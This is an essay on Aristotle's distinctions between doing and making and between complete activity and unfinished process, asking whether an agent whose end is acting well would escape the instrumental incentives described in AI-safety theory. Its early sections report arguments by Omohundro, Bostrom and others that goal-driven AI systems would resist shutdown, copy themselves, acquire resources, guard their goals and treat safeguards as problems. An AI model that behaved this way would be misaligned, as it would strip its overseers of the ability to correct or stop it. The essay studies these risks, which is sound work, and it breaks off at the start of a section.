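# Praxis and Poiesis: Aristotle's Distinction as a Model of Agency That Does Not Seek Outcomes

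## Background: two kinds of end and a question about agents

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes two kinds of end a person can act for: products, which remain when the work is over, and activities, which need not leave anything behind. The distinction has a long history in ethics and the philosophy of action. Recently, people who study artificial intelligence have taken an interest in it, because an agent whose ultimate end was an activity might lack some of the motives that would make a powerful agent dangerous.

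One person is building a house, and another is keeping a promise to repay a loan. Each has an end, something they act for the sake of. The builder's end is achieved when there is a finished house, which is separate from the building work and comes after it. The house will still be there if the builder then leaves or dies. It would also be there if a neighbour had put the roof on while the builder was ill, and a builder who wanted only the house would have nothing to regret.

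The borrower's end is harder to describe in this way. Repayment gives the lender the money, but the lender would also have it if the borrower's uncle had settled the debt without her knowledge, and then she would not have kept her promise. Her end is to repay the debt herself, and once she has done so there is no further object to inspect.

### Ends and their order

The Greek word for an end is *telos*. Aristotle explains the end of any pursuit as the thing for the sake of which people do everything else in it: health in medicine, victory in strategy, a house in architecture. *Poiesis*, or making, is activity whose end is a product distinct from the activity. *Praxis*, or doing, is action whose end is acting well, with no separate product. *Kinesis* is a process directed at an end it has not yet reached, such as building a house. *Energeia*, in the narrow sense used here, is an activity that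 contains its end and is complete at every moment, such as seeing.

Aristotle also ranks ends. Bridle-making is subordinate to riding because riders need bridles, and riding, like every other military action, is subordinate to strategy. He argues that the end of the higher art is preferable to the ends below it because people pursue the lower ends for the sake of the higher one. In the same opening chapter, he says that when an activity has a product apart from itself, the product is better than the activity. This seems to rest on similar reasoning, since people lay bricks in order to build a wall.

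Aristotle then adds that it makes no difference to this order whether the ends are activities or products. A product can exist for the sake of an activity, as a bridle does for riding. A person whose ultimate end was an activity might therefore still spend most of the day making things.

If people chose everything for the sake of something else, the series of ends would go on forever and desire would be "empty and vain". So there must be something that people want for itself, and for the sake of which they want the rest. This does not show that every chain of purposes stops at the same end. Aristotle supports that further claim by arguing that politics decides which arts a city should have and who should learn them, so its end must include the ends of the other arts. He also allows for several final ends, in which case the good will be the most final of them.

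People agree on the name of this highest good, Aristotle reports, but disagree about what it is. The name is *eudaimonia*, which translators usually render as "happiness" and which means living and faring well. To find out what it consists in, Aristotle looks at what human beings characteristically do. A lyre-player's work is to play the lyre, and a good lyre-player's is to play it well. If human beings as such have a characteristic work, it is a life of activity guided by reason, and the human good will be that activity done well, "activity of soul in accordance with virtue", over a complete life. Possessing virtue is not enough, since nobody would call a person happy who had it but slept through life. At the Olympic Games, too, the crowns go to people who compete, however strong and beautiful the others may be. The highest end, above bridles and victories, is therefore something a person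 does, rather than something a person has once the work is finished, as a builder has a house.

### Why agents with different goals would want the same means

This distinction is of interest today because of an argument from the theory of artificial intelligence. Much of that theory deals with outcome-seeking agents, which choose their acts solely by the states of the world they expect those acts to bring about. The builder who wants only the house is one example. Such agents have instrumental incentives, which are reasons to want something, such as survival, resources or control, because it helps with their other ends. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom first made the argument, claiming that agents with very different goals would have largely the same instrumental incentives.

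Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His recurring example is a chess-playing robot. In a lecture on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he warned that such a robot, if carelessly designed, would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. It would do this without malice, because it can't play chess after shutdown, which makes shutdown a very bad outcome by its own measure, and because more space, time, energy and matter would let it pursue its chess further. It would also protect its goal, since a change of goal would alter everything it does afterwards. Omohundro illustrates this with an agent that loves books until an arsonist talks it into burning them.

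In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the claim the instrumental convergence thesis and stated it more carefully. He argued that some things would increase an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He paired this with a second thesis, that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal might be, so we cannot assume that an intelligent agent will have benevolent goals.

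Bostrom derives self-preservation from a final goal that extends some way into the future. In many scenarios, an agent with such a goal will be able to make success more likely if it is still around later. It therefore has a reason now to stay around, even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to keep its present goal, since its later self is more likely to work for that goal if it still has it. Similar arguments apply to better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but one would not normally say they have a drive to do it.

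Power entered the argument a little later. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that power has little explicit role in either of the founding papers. But survival, resources and information all make an agent better able to achieve its goals, and later writers have grouped them under the heading of power.

The argument is strongest for open-ended goals, where more means always let an agent achieve more or make success more certain. An article in Scientific American imagines a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. The robot has an incentive to disable its own off switch, since it cannot fetch coffee while switched off, but that incentive seems to lapse once the coffee arrives. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot that values winning as many games of chess as possible. No number of wins is enough for this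 robot, so it always has a reason to stay switched on and to acquire another computer.

Limiting the quantity an agent aims for does not by itself ensure that the agent will stop. Bostrom considers an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it cannot be completely sure that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. If its utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, its expected utility is the probability that it has succeeded. A check that raises this probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.009, and another that raises it to 0.9999 adds a tenth as much. As long as checking uses up nothing the agent cares about and no other action offers more expected utility, the agent will keep checking and gathering resources for more checks. If it has even a slight aversion to effort, it will stop at some point.

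Several researchers have tried to turn the argument into a theorem. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a leading attempt by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). Their agent moves through a finite set of states, each carrying a reward, and tries to collect as much reward as it can, with later rewards counting for less. In one small environment, it can enter a left-hand room, a right-hand room or a permanent shutdown state. Each room has several states to move between. Turner and colleagues then shuffle the rewards among the states. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down. If that 3 is swapped with the 1 attached to a state in the right-hand room, the agent goes right instead. Because the room has several states that could receive a high reward and shutdown is only one, the agent goes right under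 at least as many shuffles as it shuts down, whatever the original rewards were.

Thorstad doubts that this reveals much about how any actual agent would behave. If we replace the shutdown state with a large sealed network of harmless states, in which the agent only counts sheep, the same method of counting favours entering the network permanently. Bostrom's thesis also combines the claim that certain things would help many agents with their goals and the claim that those agents will pursue them, which Thorstad separates. He says money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Tarsney is more sympathetic to the original idea and finds "an element of truth" in it. But he proves that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something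 about what the agent wants, and he expects the idea to predict most about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

Thorstad's separation is fair, and an incentive, as the term is used here, is only a reason, which other reasons may outweigh. Still, something has to outweigh an agent's reason to seize control, and this is unnecessary if the agent never had that reason.

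The formal work also assumes that an agent's ends are states or outcomes. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states. Tarsney's agent has a utility function over final outcomes, and at each choice it considers only what it can still bring about, not its own past choices. For such an agent, a promise made last month matters today only through its effects. One could include keeping the promise in the description of the outcome, but then the borrower starts to look like the builder, with a kept promise as the product. Whether Aristotle's distinction can serve as a model of agency depends partly on whether any of it survives this redescription.

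### The question

Aristotle's philosophy can also help explain why the incentives arise. In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) draws on Aristotle's notion of hypothetical necessity, which concerns the conditions that must hold if a given end is to come about. Fourie argues that when people impose an end on an AI system and the system pursues it over a long horizon, tendencies such as self-preservation and resource acquisition arise as structural features, which people will have to manage because technical fixes will not remove them. If the incentives follow from the end in this way, the next question is what would follow from a different kind of end.

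If an agent's ultimate end is acting well (*eupraxia*) rather than a product, do its incentives to survive, acquire resources, keep its goals unchanged and seek control disappear, weaken, or return in another form? They would disappear if acting well gave the agent no reason to secure its own future or its means. They would weaken if such reasons remained but soon ceased to apply, or if other reasons regularly overrode them. They would return in another form if, for instance, the agent wanted to keep acting well for as long as possible, or needed money and influence to act well at all.

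Knowing that the end is an activity does not settle this question, as the chess robot shows. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the robot the goal of playing good chess, which is an activity, like playing the lyre well. Yet from this goal he derives reasons to avoid shutdown, get more resources, resist any change of goal and make copies of itself. These reasons follow directly if the goal is that there should be as much good chess as possible. It is much less clear what follows if the goal is to play well when it plays. Robots with these two goals might make exactly the same moves in a game and differ only in how they respond when someone tries to switch them off.

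The question therefore bears on whether a capable agent would accept correction. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* notes that roboticists often reassure nervous people that they can always unplug the machine. This is least reassuring when a capable agent has an open-ended outcome to pursue, which is when people most need reassurance. Unplugging the agent or rewriting its goal would keep it from achieving that outcome, so it has a reason to prevent both, and the more capable it is, the better it will be at preventing them. Its designers could add a safeguard, such as a strong aversion to tampering with itself, but Omohundro expected little from such safeguards because an intelligent system would treat them as problems to solve. An agent with no stake in what shutdown prevents would not need a safeguard of this kind.

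*After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay in The Gradient, asks whether an AI mathematician devoted to doing excellent mathematics would try to extend its lifespan or gain computing power only by impressing people with its work. It considers the prospects for such restraint good but not simple, and dwells on the difficulty of saying where doing mathematics stops. A human mathematician who picks up a pen is presumably doing mathematics, while one who takes the bus to the office perhaps is not. For the AI, the corresponding activities range from opening a programming console and searching the web for new papers to harvesting the Earth for computing power.

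## Energeia and kinesis: complete activity and unfinished process

Aristotle distinguishes between activities by when a person who is doing something has done it. A builder stopped by rain halfway through the job has not built a house, so building is a *kinesis*, or unfinished process. Seeing is an *energeia*, or complete activity, because a woman called away while looking at the sea has still seen it. The difference bears on an agent's incentives because the agent would seem to lose less from an interruption when nothing remains unfinished.

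### The test in the *Metaphysics*

Aristotle gives a test for telling *energeia* from *kinesis* at the end of *Metaphysics* IX.6 (1048b18-35, translated by W. D. Ross, 1924). The rest of the chapter explains *energeia* in a much wider sense, as actuality in contrast to potentiality. Aristotle declines to define actuality and offers an analogy instead. Someone who is building is to someone who can build as someone awake is to someone asleep, or as someone who is seeing is to someone who has sight but whose eyes are shut. Building is an *energeia* in this wide sense, but in the last lines of the chapter he uses the word more narrowly, and building counts as a *kinesis*.

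Aristotle starts with the example of slimming. While a person is losing weight, the body is changing towards a condition it has not reached. That condition is the limit of the process and what the person wants. He concludes that slimming is not an action, or at least not a complete one, because an action in the full sense has its end present in it.

Aristotle compares what a person is doing with what the person has done. Someone who sees the sea has, at the same moment, seen it. Someone who understands why the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles has already understood it. Likewise, someone who is living well has lived well, and someone who is happy has been happy. But a student who is learning the proof about triangles has not yet learnt it, and a patient who is getting well has not yet got well. A builder at work on a house has not yet built it, and a person walking somewhere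 has not yet walked there. Learning and understanding can concern the same proof, but the learner has not yet reached the end that the person who understands already has.

Aristotle argues that living well is not a process like slimming, because if it were, it would have to stop at some point. A slimmer who has reached the intended weight cannot go on slimming towards it. Polansky (1982), in *Aristotle's Demarcation of the Senses of Energeia in Metaphysics IX,6*, clarifies that living well may end, but it never has to end because it has reached its goal.

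Two chapters later, Aristotle says that where an activity is located depends on whether it produces something apart from itself. Building produces a house, so he locates the building in the house that is going up, and weaving is similarly in the cloth. When nothing results apart from the activity, the activity is in the agent, as seeing is in the person who sees and life is in the soul. He infers that well-being is in the soul too, since it is a kind of life. This fits the earlier example of the neighbour who puts the roof on while the builder is ill. The neighbour can finish the job because the unfinished house is there on the plot, whereas nobody can finish another person's seeing in that way.

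Aristotle still treats building as more than a means. He says that people acquire the art of building in order to build, so the act is more of an end than the ability is, even though the house is a further end.

### Pleasure and the temple

Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* contains a similar comparison, in a discussion of pleasure. Some thinkers had described pleasure as a movement or a coming into being. Aristotle replies that pleasure is like seeing, which lacks nothing that could arrive later and complete its form. A pleasure that goes on for longer does not thereby become more fully a pleasure. (Whether it becomes a better thing to have is a separate matter.)

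When masons build a temple, fitting the stones together and fluting the columns differ in kind from each other and from making the temple. According to *Nicomachean Ethics* 10.4, laying the foundation and making the triglyphs, the grooved blocks above the columns, are incomplete because each produces only part of the design. Building the whole temple is complete because it needs nothing more, but no moment during the work contains a complete process. Walking has the same structure, because its starting point and destination make it the particular walk it is. The first half of a journey is therefore a different journey from the whole.

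Seeing has no stages of this kind. Aristotle says that seeing, like a point or a unit, has no coming into being. In *Controversias en la recepción analítica de Metafísica IX 6 1048b18-35*, a survey of the modern debate, Avaria Decombe (2025) reports a test from the *Ethics* that the translator Ross pointed out in his commentary on the *Metaphysics*. One can be quick or slow to begin a complete activity, but one cannot engage in it quickly or slowly. A mason can build a wall quickly, and a guest may quickly come to enjoy a party, but it makes little sense to say that the guest is enjoying it quickly.

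### Tense and aspect

The test in the *Metaphysics* sounds odd in English. "Has seen" seems to describe the past, so "she sees and has seen" suggests two episodes of seeing, one now and one earlier. We need to separate tense from aspect to find out whether Aristotle means this.

Tense places a situation in time, usually before, during or after the moment of speaking. Aspect is how the speaker presents the situation's shape. "She built a house" and "she was building a house" are both in the past tense, but only the first implies that a house ever existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* uses the linguist Bernard Comrie's definitions, in which perfective aspect presents a situation as a single whole, without separating its phases, and imperfective aspect presents its internal structure. Verbs also differ in aspect through their meanings alone. For example, English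 speakers say "she is building" but not "she is knowing", because state verbs like "know" do not normally take the progressive form.

Ross's "has seen" translates a Greek perfect. Avaria Decombe, drawing on Aryeh Kosman (2013), explains that the ancient Greek perfect is a kind of present that marks an action as complete. A builder who has built a house must have spent time building it, but this follows from the nature of building, not from the grammar of the perfect. So a person can have seen the sea, in this sense, at the first instant of seeing it. Polansky draws this consequence explicitly and contrasts seeing with building, where "has built" becomes true only after some work.

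The point about aspect removes an objection to the test. If the perfect referred to the past, and the present and the perfect always went together for complete activities, then anyone who has lived would be living now, which is false of the dead. John Ackrill, whose 1965 essay began the modern debate, could not accept that the present followed from the perfect. According to Jonathan Beere (2009), whose reading Avaria Decombe also sets out, Ackrill's mistake was to treat the Greek perfect as a past tense. If it marks completion, the claim is only that seeing achieves its end whenever it is going on.

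### What the test sorts

Ackrill was replying to Gilbert Ryle, who had used Aristotle's distinction in the 1950s to argue that seeing is not a process. Ryle compared "see" with verbs such as "win" and "find". A runner may spend ten minutes running a race but does not spend ten minutes winning it, and Ryle thought that seeing, like winning, was over in an instant. On his view, anything that continues afterwards is watching or examining.

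Ackrill objected that this puts complete activities outside time, when Aristotle's examples plainly include things that go on, such as living. He thought the important question was whether an activity's nature limits how long it can continue. Avaria Decombe quotes Ackrill's argument about learning. If I have learnt something, I cannot go on learning it, and if I can go on, that only shows I have not learnt it properly. Kosman calls processes of this kind suicidal, because they bring about their own end by succeeding.

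Winning a race remains an awkward example. It seems to be identical with its end, since to win is already to have won, yet nobody can keep on winning a race as they can keep on living. Beere answers that winning marks the end of a process, when one of the runners reaches the line first, and is not a further action on top of running. This seems right, and it means that a complete activity requires more than the absence of a gap between doing and having done. The agent must also be doing something that could continue.

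Ackrill kept Ryle's use of the test as a way of sorting verbs. Polansky describes how the test, used this way, seems to misclassify both complete and incomplete activities. Aristotle seems to want hearing and enjoying to be complete, but a listener halfway through a symphony is hearing the symphony and has not yet heard it. Walking and building are supposed to be incomplete, but if we ignore where the walker is going or what the builder is putting up, anyone who is walking has already walked, and anyone who is building has already built.

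These results are less damaging if the test is about events rather than verbs. "Walk" is the same verb whether a person is wandering in a park or hurrying to the market, but the two walks relate differently to what the walker wants. On this reading, the match or mismatch between present and perfect is a sign of how a particular event is related to its end, and it need not hold for every sentence that uses the verb. Aristotle's choice of examples gives this reading some support. He lists living and living well separately, and Avaria Decombe reports that Myles Burnyeat (2008) thought he would hardly have done so if he had been concerned with verbs themselves. Beere goes further and denies that the test is a sorting device at all. He takes it to be another way of saying that a complete activity is the same thing as its end.

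A drawback of the reading in terms of events is that we have to know someone's end before we can apply the test, so we cannot use the test to discover that end. For example, a person watching someone walk down a road may be unable to say whether the walk is already complete.

### Three hard cases

Kosman distinguishes walking from strolling. Aristotle's walker, he suggests, is going from one place to another, such as from Anaheim to Azusa, so the walk, like building a house, has a definite end point. A stroll has none. Polansky is stricter and holds that even aimless walking could never be a complete activity. When we say in mid-stroll that someone "has walked", we refer to the part of the path already covered, whereas "has seen" refers to the present moment. He limits complete activities to perception, thought, emotion, desire, choice, and living well, which combines the others.

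Polansky's limit fits Aristotle's examples, and a person out for a stroll does move from one place to another, as a traveller does. But if she strolls for its own sake, she gets what she wants with every step, and she leaves no errand undone if she turns back after ten minutes. Whether we call the stroll complete depends on whether we are describing her movement across the park, which is a process, or her end, which she can achieve without reaching the other side.

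Playing a piece of music through is harder to classify. By both of Aristotle's criteria it is an unfinished process until the final bar, although its lack of a product might suggest a complete activity. At the end of a sonata's slow movement, a pianist is playing the sonata but has not played it. The parts also differ in kind, much as fitting stones differs from fluting a column, because an opening theme and its return near the close have different places in the whole.

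At the same time, however, she is playing the piano and has played the piano. If she only wanted to play, she already has what she wanted, but if she wanted to play the whole sonata, she does not. Having no separate product is therefore different from being complete at every moment. The goal of playing a sonata through is part of the playing, but she reaches it only when she finishes the sonata.

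The difficulty for listeners is that the music takes time. Kosman begins his answer with the example of seeing a man called Stein fall downstairs. While Stein is falling, one has not yet seen him fall, which seems to make the seeing incomplete. Kosman replies that this confuses the seeing with the fall. The fall has different stages, since Stein is on the second floor at one moment and at the bottom of the stairs at another, but the act of seeing is the same throughout. Similarly, in Avaria Decombe's report of his view, a listener can have completely enjoyed a symphony without having enjoyed a complete symphony. But no one can have completely built a building without having built a complete building.

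Polansky reaches a similar result from Aristotle's theory of perception, in which a perceiver takes in the form of a thing without its matter. He argues that although a symphony takes time, apprehending its form does not, so hearing can be complete at every moment while the music is still unfinished. Kosman's version is more convincing because it does not require the listener to have grasped the whole work by the first few bars.

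It works better for enjoying than for hearing, though. Someone who buys a ticket to hear all of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony achieves that end only at the last chord, but their enjoyment can be complete throughout. If a fire alarm stops the performance during the slow movement, they will not have heard the whole symphony, but what they had already enjoyed is no less complete.

### Burnyeat's challenge

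Burnyeat argued in 2008 that it is a mistake to read the *Metaphysics* and the *Ethics* together, as this section has done so far. In the summary published with the 2022 reprint of his essay, *Kinēsis vs. energeia*, he accepts that Aristotle probably wrote the eighteen lines that draw the distinction, but denies that he wrote them for Book IX of the *Metaphysics*. He calls them "a freak performance" and says that scholars should not import the distinction into other works, including Book X of the *Ethics*.

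Burnyeat's case begins with the manuscripts, which fall into two main families. Avaria Decombe relates that the passage is well attested in one family and absent from the other. Burnyeat thought the gap was too long to be a copyist's slip. He hypothesized that someone wrote the lines in the margin as a note and that they later entered the text. He suspected that they came from a discussion of ethics.

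He also found that they did not fit their surroundings. The chapter aims to explain what it is for something to be "in actuality", and its closing sentence returns to that topic without referring to the passage. According to Burnyeat, the chapter is about being in actuality, while the passage is about actuality itself. Greek marks this difference by case, using the dative for being in actuality and the nominative for actuality itself.

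The third part of the case concerns Aristotle's other works. In the *Physics* and *On the Soul*, he describes change as a sort of *energeia*, though an incomplete one, whereas in the disputed lines *energeia* and *kinesis* exclude each other. He also combines "sees" and "has seen" in a work on fallacies and in a puzzle about how sound travels, but Burnyeat found only one text in which Aristotle uses the combination to decide what counts as an *energeia*. Burnyeat also rejected the discussion of pleasure as a parallel. Aristotle says there that movements are incomplete and that pleasure is not a movement, but he does not use the word *energeia* in the lines that make this comparison.

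### The replies

In *Being as Activity* (2019), Francisco Gonzalez argues that none of Burnyeat's philological, philosophical or historical arguments succeeds. One of his replies concerns the grammatical cases. Avaria Decombe reports that a manuscript containing the passage also has the nominative a little earlier in the chapter, where a modern editor had changed it to the dative. Aristotle therefore moves from one form to the other within two lines without signalling a change of subject. Gonzalez also argues that Book IX needs the passage because it connects *energeia* with being an end and prepares for Aristotle's highest being, an unmoved mover that is fully active without undergoing any change.

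Kosman answers the complaint that Aristotle treats building as an *energeia* in the first half of the chapter and as a *kinesis* in the second. Aristotle first mentions building as the exercise of the builder's ability, then considers it as a process leading to a house. One event can fit both descriptions, so the two halves need not contradict each other.

Burnyeat found only one ancient or medieval writer who clearly knew the passage, the Byzantine commentator Michael of Ephesus, who had apparently not read it in his copy of the *Metaphysics*. In *The Ancient Reception of the Distinction Between 'Activity' (Energeia) and 'Motion' (Kinêsis)* (2025), Gonzalez argues that commentators knew it well and argued about it. He thinks that Plotinus criticized the passage, that Iamblichus replied to him, and that Simplicius later discussed the critique in support of Iamblichus. If he is right, the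 passage was much less obscure than Burnyeat supposed, although this would not by itself prove where Aristotle meant it to go.

In *The Non-kinetic Origins of Aristotle's Concept of Ἐνέργεια*, Chame (2022) finds the distinction between activity and motion already in the *Protrepticus*, an early work urging people to take up philosophy. Several scholars have held instead that Aristotle first thought of all activity as motion and only later recognised a kind that is not. In the *Protrepticus*, Aristotle argues that if thinking were productive, it would produce something other than itself, as the art of building produces a house. He compares thinking to sight, which people would choose even if nothing came of it except seeing. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, he says that the work of the builder's art is the house, not the building of it, while the work of sight is seeing.

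In the *Protrepticus*, however, Aristotle also calls being awake a *kinesis*, which is awkward evidence for the other side. Chame responds that human activities usually involve motions, and that Aristotle sometimes emphasises the motions and sometimes the activity they make possible. Following Gonzalez, he also takes an "incomplete *energeia*" to be a deficient case of *energeia*, roughly as a half-built house is a deficient case of a house, and denies that it is one species among others. If he is right, the language of the *Physics* is compatible with the sharper contrast in the *Metaphysics*.

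Chame gives good reason to doubt that the general idea behind the passage appears only there. From early on, Aristotle separated activities that are their own ends from those whose ends lie elsewhere. Chame also observes that Aristotle describes complete activity in Book 10 of the *Ethics*, just after the lines that Burnyeat set aside. But the early texts mostly distinguish activities by whether they have a product or an end beyond themselves. They do not include the claim that present and perfect hold together at every moment, and the sonata shows that an activity can lack a further end without meeting that condition. A narrower version of Burnyeat's claim therefore survives, namely that the test appears as a criterion for *energeia* in only one place. Burnyeat's position on the manuscripts also remains strong. Chame notes that scholars have widely accepted Burnyeat's results, though Gonzalez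 and Carlo Natali have recently dissented.

### What this means for praxis

The dispute affects how much we can say about *praxis*, action whose end is acting well. In the eighteen lines, Aristotle uses *praxis* for the things he is dividing, and says that an action in the full sense has its end present in it. If Burnyeat is right, this passage of the *Metaphysics* is not enough to show that every *praxis* in the *Ethics* is complete at every moment, because it would be a fragment from an unknown discussion. Whether or not he is right, the passage at first uses *praxis* more broadly than the contrast with making allows, since it includes slimming as an incomplete example.

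Aristotle's claim in the *Ethics* that seeing and pleasure are complete at any moment would still stand, because it does not rely on the disputed lines. It would not follow that keeping a promise is complete in the same way. Even if Gonzalez is right that the passage belongs where it stands, its example is living well, and a life can go well throughout while many things in it remain unfinished.

Suppose the borrower from earlier has agreed to repay her loan in ten monthly instalments. After the third, she is acting as she should and has already acted as she should, but she is still repaying the loan and has not yet repaid it. As Chame describes his view, Natali holds that human action always involves motions, but that some actions are more than the sum of their motions. Keeping faith with a lender might be an action of this kind, already complete in each payment, or it might be more like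 playing a sonata through, which is complete only at the end. To decide which, we would need to know what the borrower's end is when she acts well.

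## Praxis and poiesis: doing and making

According to Aristotle, when the borrower acts well, her end is acting well itself, or *eupraxia*. This sounds circular, but much of its content comes from Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he contrasts doing (*praxis*) with making (*poiesis*) to explain how deciding what to do differs from working out how to build a house.

### The distinction in Book VI

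In chapter 2, Aristotle argues that action originates in choice, which combines desire with reasoning towards an end. Thought alone moves nobody. A student can prove that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles without being moved to do anything. Thought leads to action only when it is practical and aims at an end, and Aristotle adds that this kind of thought also governs productive thought.

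Aristotle argues that everyone who makes something makes it for an end. The thing made is an end only in a qualified sense, because it is the end of a particular operation and serves a further purpose. What a person does can be an end without qualification, since "good action is an end, and desire aims at this". A house, for example, is the end of building, and it determines where the bricks go and when the work is finished, but not whether anyone should build it. To decide that, the builder has to consider who needs shelter, what else the money could be used for and whose land it is.

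Müller (2018), in *Practical and Productive Thinking in Aristotle*, illustrates how practical thought rules productive thought with an example from Aristotle's work on the movement of animals. A man needs a covering. A coat is a covering, so he concludes that he has to make a coat. He then works out what the coat requires, and what that requires in turn, until he reaches something he can do at once. The first piece of reasoning begins with his own need and ends in a decision, while the second begins with the coat and would be the same for anyone who wanted to make one.

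Müller thinks the crucial difference is how each kind of reasoning relates to desire. In practical thinking, people want the thing they are trying to achieve, and this desire explains why they are thinking about it. In productive thinking, the goal of the reasoning may not be what the person wants. Suppose that Joe, a house-builder, works out how to add a room to his friend Luca's house. Joe doesn't want a room. He wants to help Luca, who wants his growing family to be more comfortable. Luca can truthfully say that he is building a room even if he leaves the calculations and the bricklaying to Joe, as long as he makes the decision to build it himself.

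The same point applies to the borrower. She can keep her promise by sending her brother to the lender with the money, because the decision to repay is still hers. If her uncle pays without her knowledge, the decision is his.

Aristotle states the distinction most bluntly in Chapter 4. Things that could be otherwise include both what people make and what people do. He says that making and doing are different but offers little argument, relying instead on discussions outside his school. He infers that the reasoned ability to do is different from the reasoned ability to make and that neither includes the other. In a 1926 translation, "doing is not a form of making, nor making a form of doing". Building a house is therefore not a kind of doing in his sense, even though it is something people do, and good deeds are not products of making.

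In chapter 5, Aristotle gives the reason. Making has an end other than itself, but action cannot, "for good action itself is its end". The Greek also permits a weaker reading, on which a person may act for the sake of a further end, such as living well as a whole, as long as that end is also something done. On either reading, the claim is about good action. A merchant who cheats a customer is also acting, in Aristotle's strict sense, because he chooses to cheat and the choice reflects his character. But he cheats for the money and not for the sake of cheating, as a review of Carlo Natali's essays on Aristotle, *L'action efficace*, points out in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

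### Craft and practical wisdom

Aristotle uses the distinction to separate two excellences of thought. *Techne*, craft or art, is the reasoned ability to make something. It deals with things that may or may not come to exist and whose origin is in the maker, so it excludes things that exist by necessity or grow by nature. *Phronesis*, practical wisdom, is excellence in reasoning about how to act well.

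A craftsman's success is never quite certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne* explains this with Aristotle's example of a physician who reasons that health requires a uniform state of the body, which in turn requires heat. Heat usually produces that state, but something unusual can prevent this, so even a physician with complete medical knowledge can heal reliably but not always.

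The practically wise person deliberates about the good life in general, whereas a doctor deliberates about health. Aristotle names Pericles as an example, because people like him can see what is good for themselves and for human beings in general. Practical wisdom takes experience of particular situations. For example, knowing that light meats are wholesome is of little use to someone who doesn't know that chicken is a light meat. The need for experience is why young people can become good mathematicians but do not seem to become practically wise.

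Aristotle also distinguishes craft from practical wisdom by comparing deliberate and unintentional errors. In craft, a person who errs willingly is preferable to one who errs unwillingly, whereas in practical wisdom, as in the virtues, the reverse is true. A carpenter who cuts a bad joint on purpose to show an apprentice what one looks like is a better carpenter than a colleague who cuts a bad joint while trying to cut a good one. But a man who knowingly pays a friend less than he owes is worse than a man who underpays because he gets the sum wrong.

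The sign works because the same skill can serve opposite ends. Echeñique (2018) contrasts a doctor's knowledge, which enables her both to cure and to kill, with a virtue of character, which disposes its owner only to act and feel well. Something other than the skill must therefore settle how the doctor uses it, and Aristotle says in the *Metaphysics* that this is desire or decision. If she poisons a patient, her medical knowledge explains how she managed it but not why she wanted to. Practical wisdom includes aiming at the right end, so a person who does wrong deliberately lacks it rather than misuses it.

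Chapter 5 gives four arguments, of unequal strength, that practical wisdom is not a craft. Polansky (2011), in *Technē in Aristotle's Ethics*, a review of Tom Angier's book of that name, reports Angier's view that three of them may beg the question: that crafts have narrow subjects, that there is excellence in craft but not in practical wisdom (which is already an excellence), and that crafts can produce opposite results. Someone who believes that virtue is a craft could reply that it is an unusual one, with the whole of human life as its subject and no good use for deliberate mistakes.

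Angier finds compelling the argument that making and doing are different, and he takes the difference to lie in how we evaluate them. We can judge a product without asking about its maker's motives, but we cannot judge an action without asking what the agent was aiming at and why. Polansky agrees. The difference also makes sense of Aristotle's sign. A joint made badly on purpose is as bad as one made badly by accident, and we think better of the carpenter who did it on purpose only when we judge her skill instead of the joint. But when a man underpays his friend, whether he meant to is part of what we are judging.

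### What acting well is

Acting well takes more than performing the right movements. In Müller's example, a man cleaning the windows of a bank could make the same movements whether he is earning a wage or planning a robbery. In Book II of the *Ethics*, Aristotle says that the products of craft have their value in themselves, whereas a virtuous act is done virtuously only if the agent acts with knowledge, chooses the act for itself, and does so from a firm and settled character. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, he says that we should judge character by decisions rather than deeds, because people can be forced to do bad things but nobody can be forced to decide.

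Aristotle also says that a person can reach the right result through a false step in reasoning, and he does not count this as excellent deliberation. Müller gives the example of someone who buys a friend opera tickets because the friend loves singing. The friend turns out to hate operatic singing but enjoys the evening because of the staging and the music. The present was a success, though the giver's reason for choosing it was mistaken.

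Acting well is also different from feeling satisfied. A clever but bad man may get what he set out to get and be delighted with it, yet Aristotle says that he will have got himself "a great evil". A brave soldier can act well while suffering wounds he would rather not have. Aristotle allows in Book III that exercising a virtue is pleasant only so far as it reaches its end.

Finally, acting well is an activity rather than a state that remains after the act. The translator Reeve, in notes on the opening of the *Ethics*, explains it as the use of a virtuous state of character, so the end is using that state. Repaying a loan may well leave the borrower more honest and the lender more trusting, and both are worth having. But if the borrower repaid only to become an honest person, she would be treating her character as a product, as a builder treats a house.

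*Eupraxia* can refer to a single act, but it can also refer to living well in general as a human being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies as the end of practical wisdom. The borrower who repays her loan with money her children need for food may keep her promise without acting well, because acting well depends on everything that matters in the situation.

### Why the two distinctions do not coincide

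Doing seems to correspond to complete activity (*energeia*) and making to unfinished process (*kinesis*). The clearest textual support for this is in the *Magna Moralia*. According to Johnstone's *Prolegomena to a Critical Edition of the Aristotelian Magna Moralia* (1997), all the manuscripts attribute this work to Aristotle, but some modern scholars deny that he wrote it. *Magna Moralia* I.34 says that housebuilding has the house as an end beyond the making, whereas playing the lyre has no end beyond the playing. It concludes that practical wisdom is concerned with doing and craft with making.

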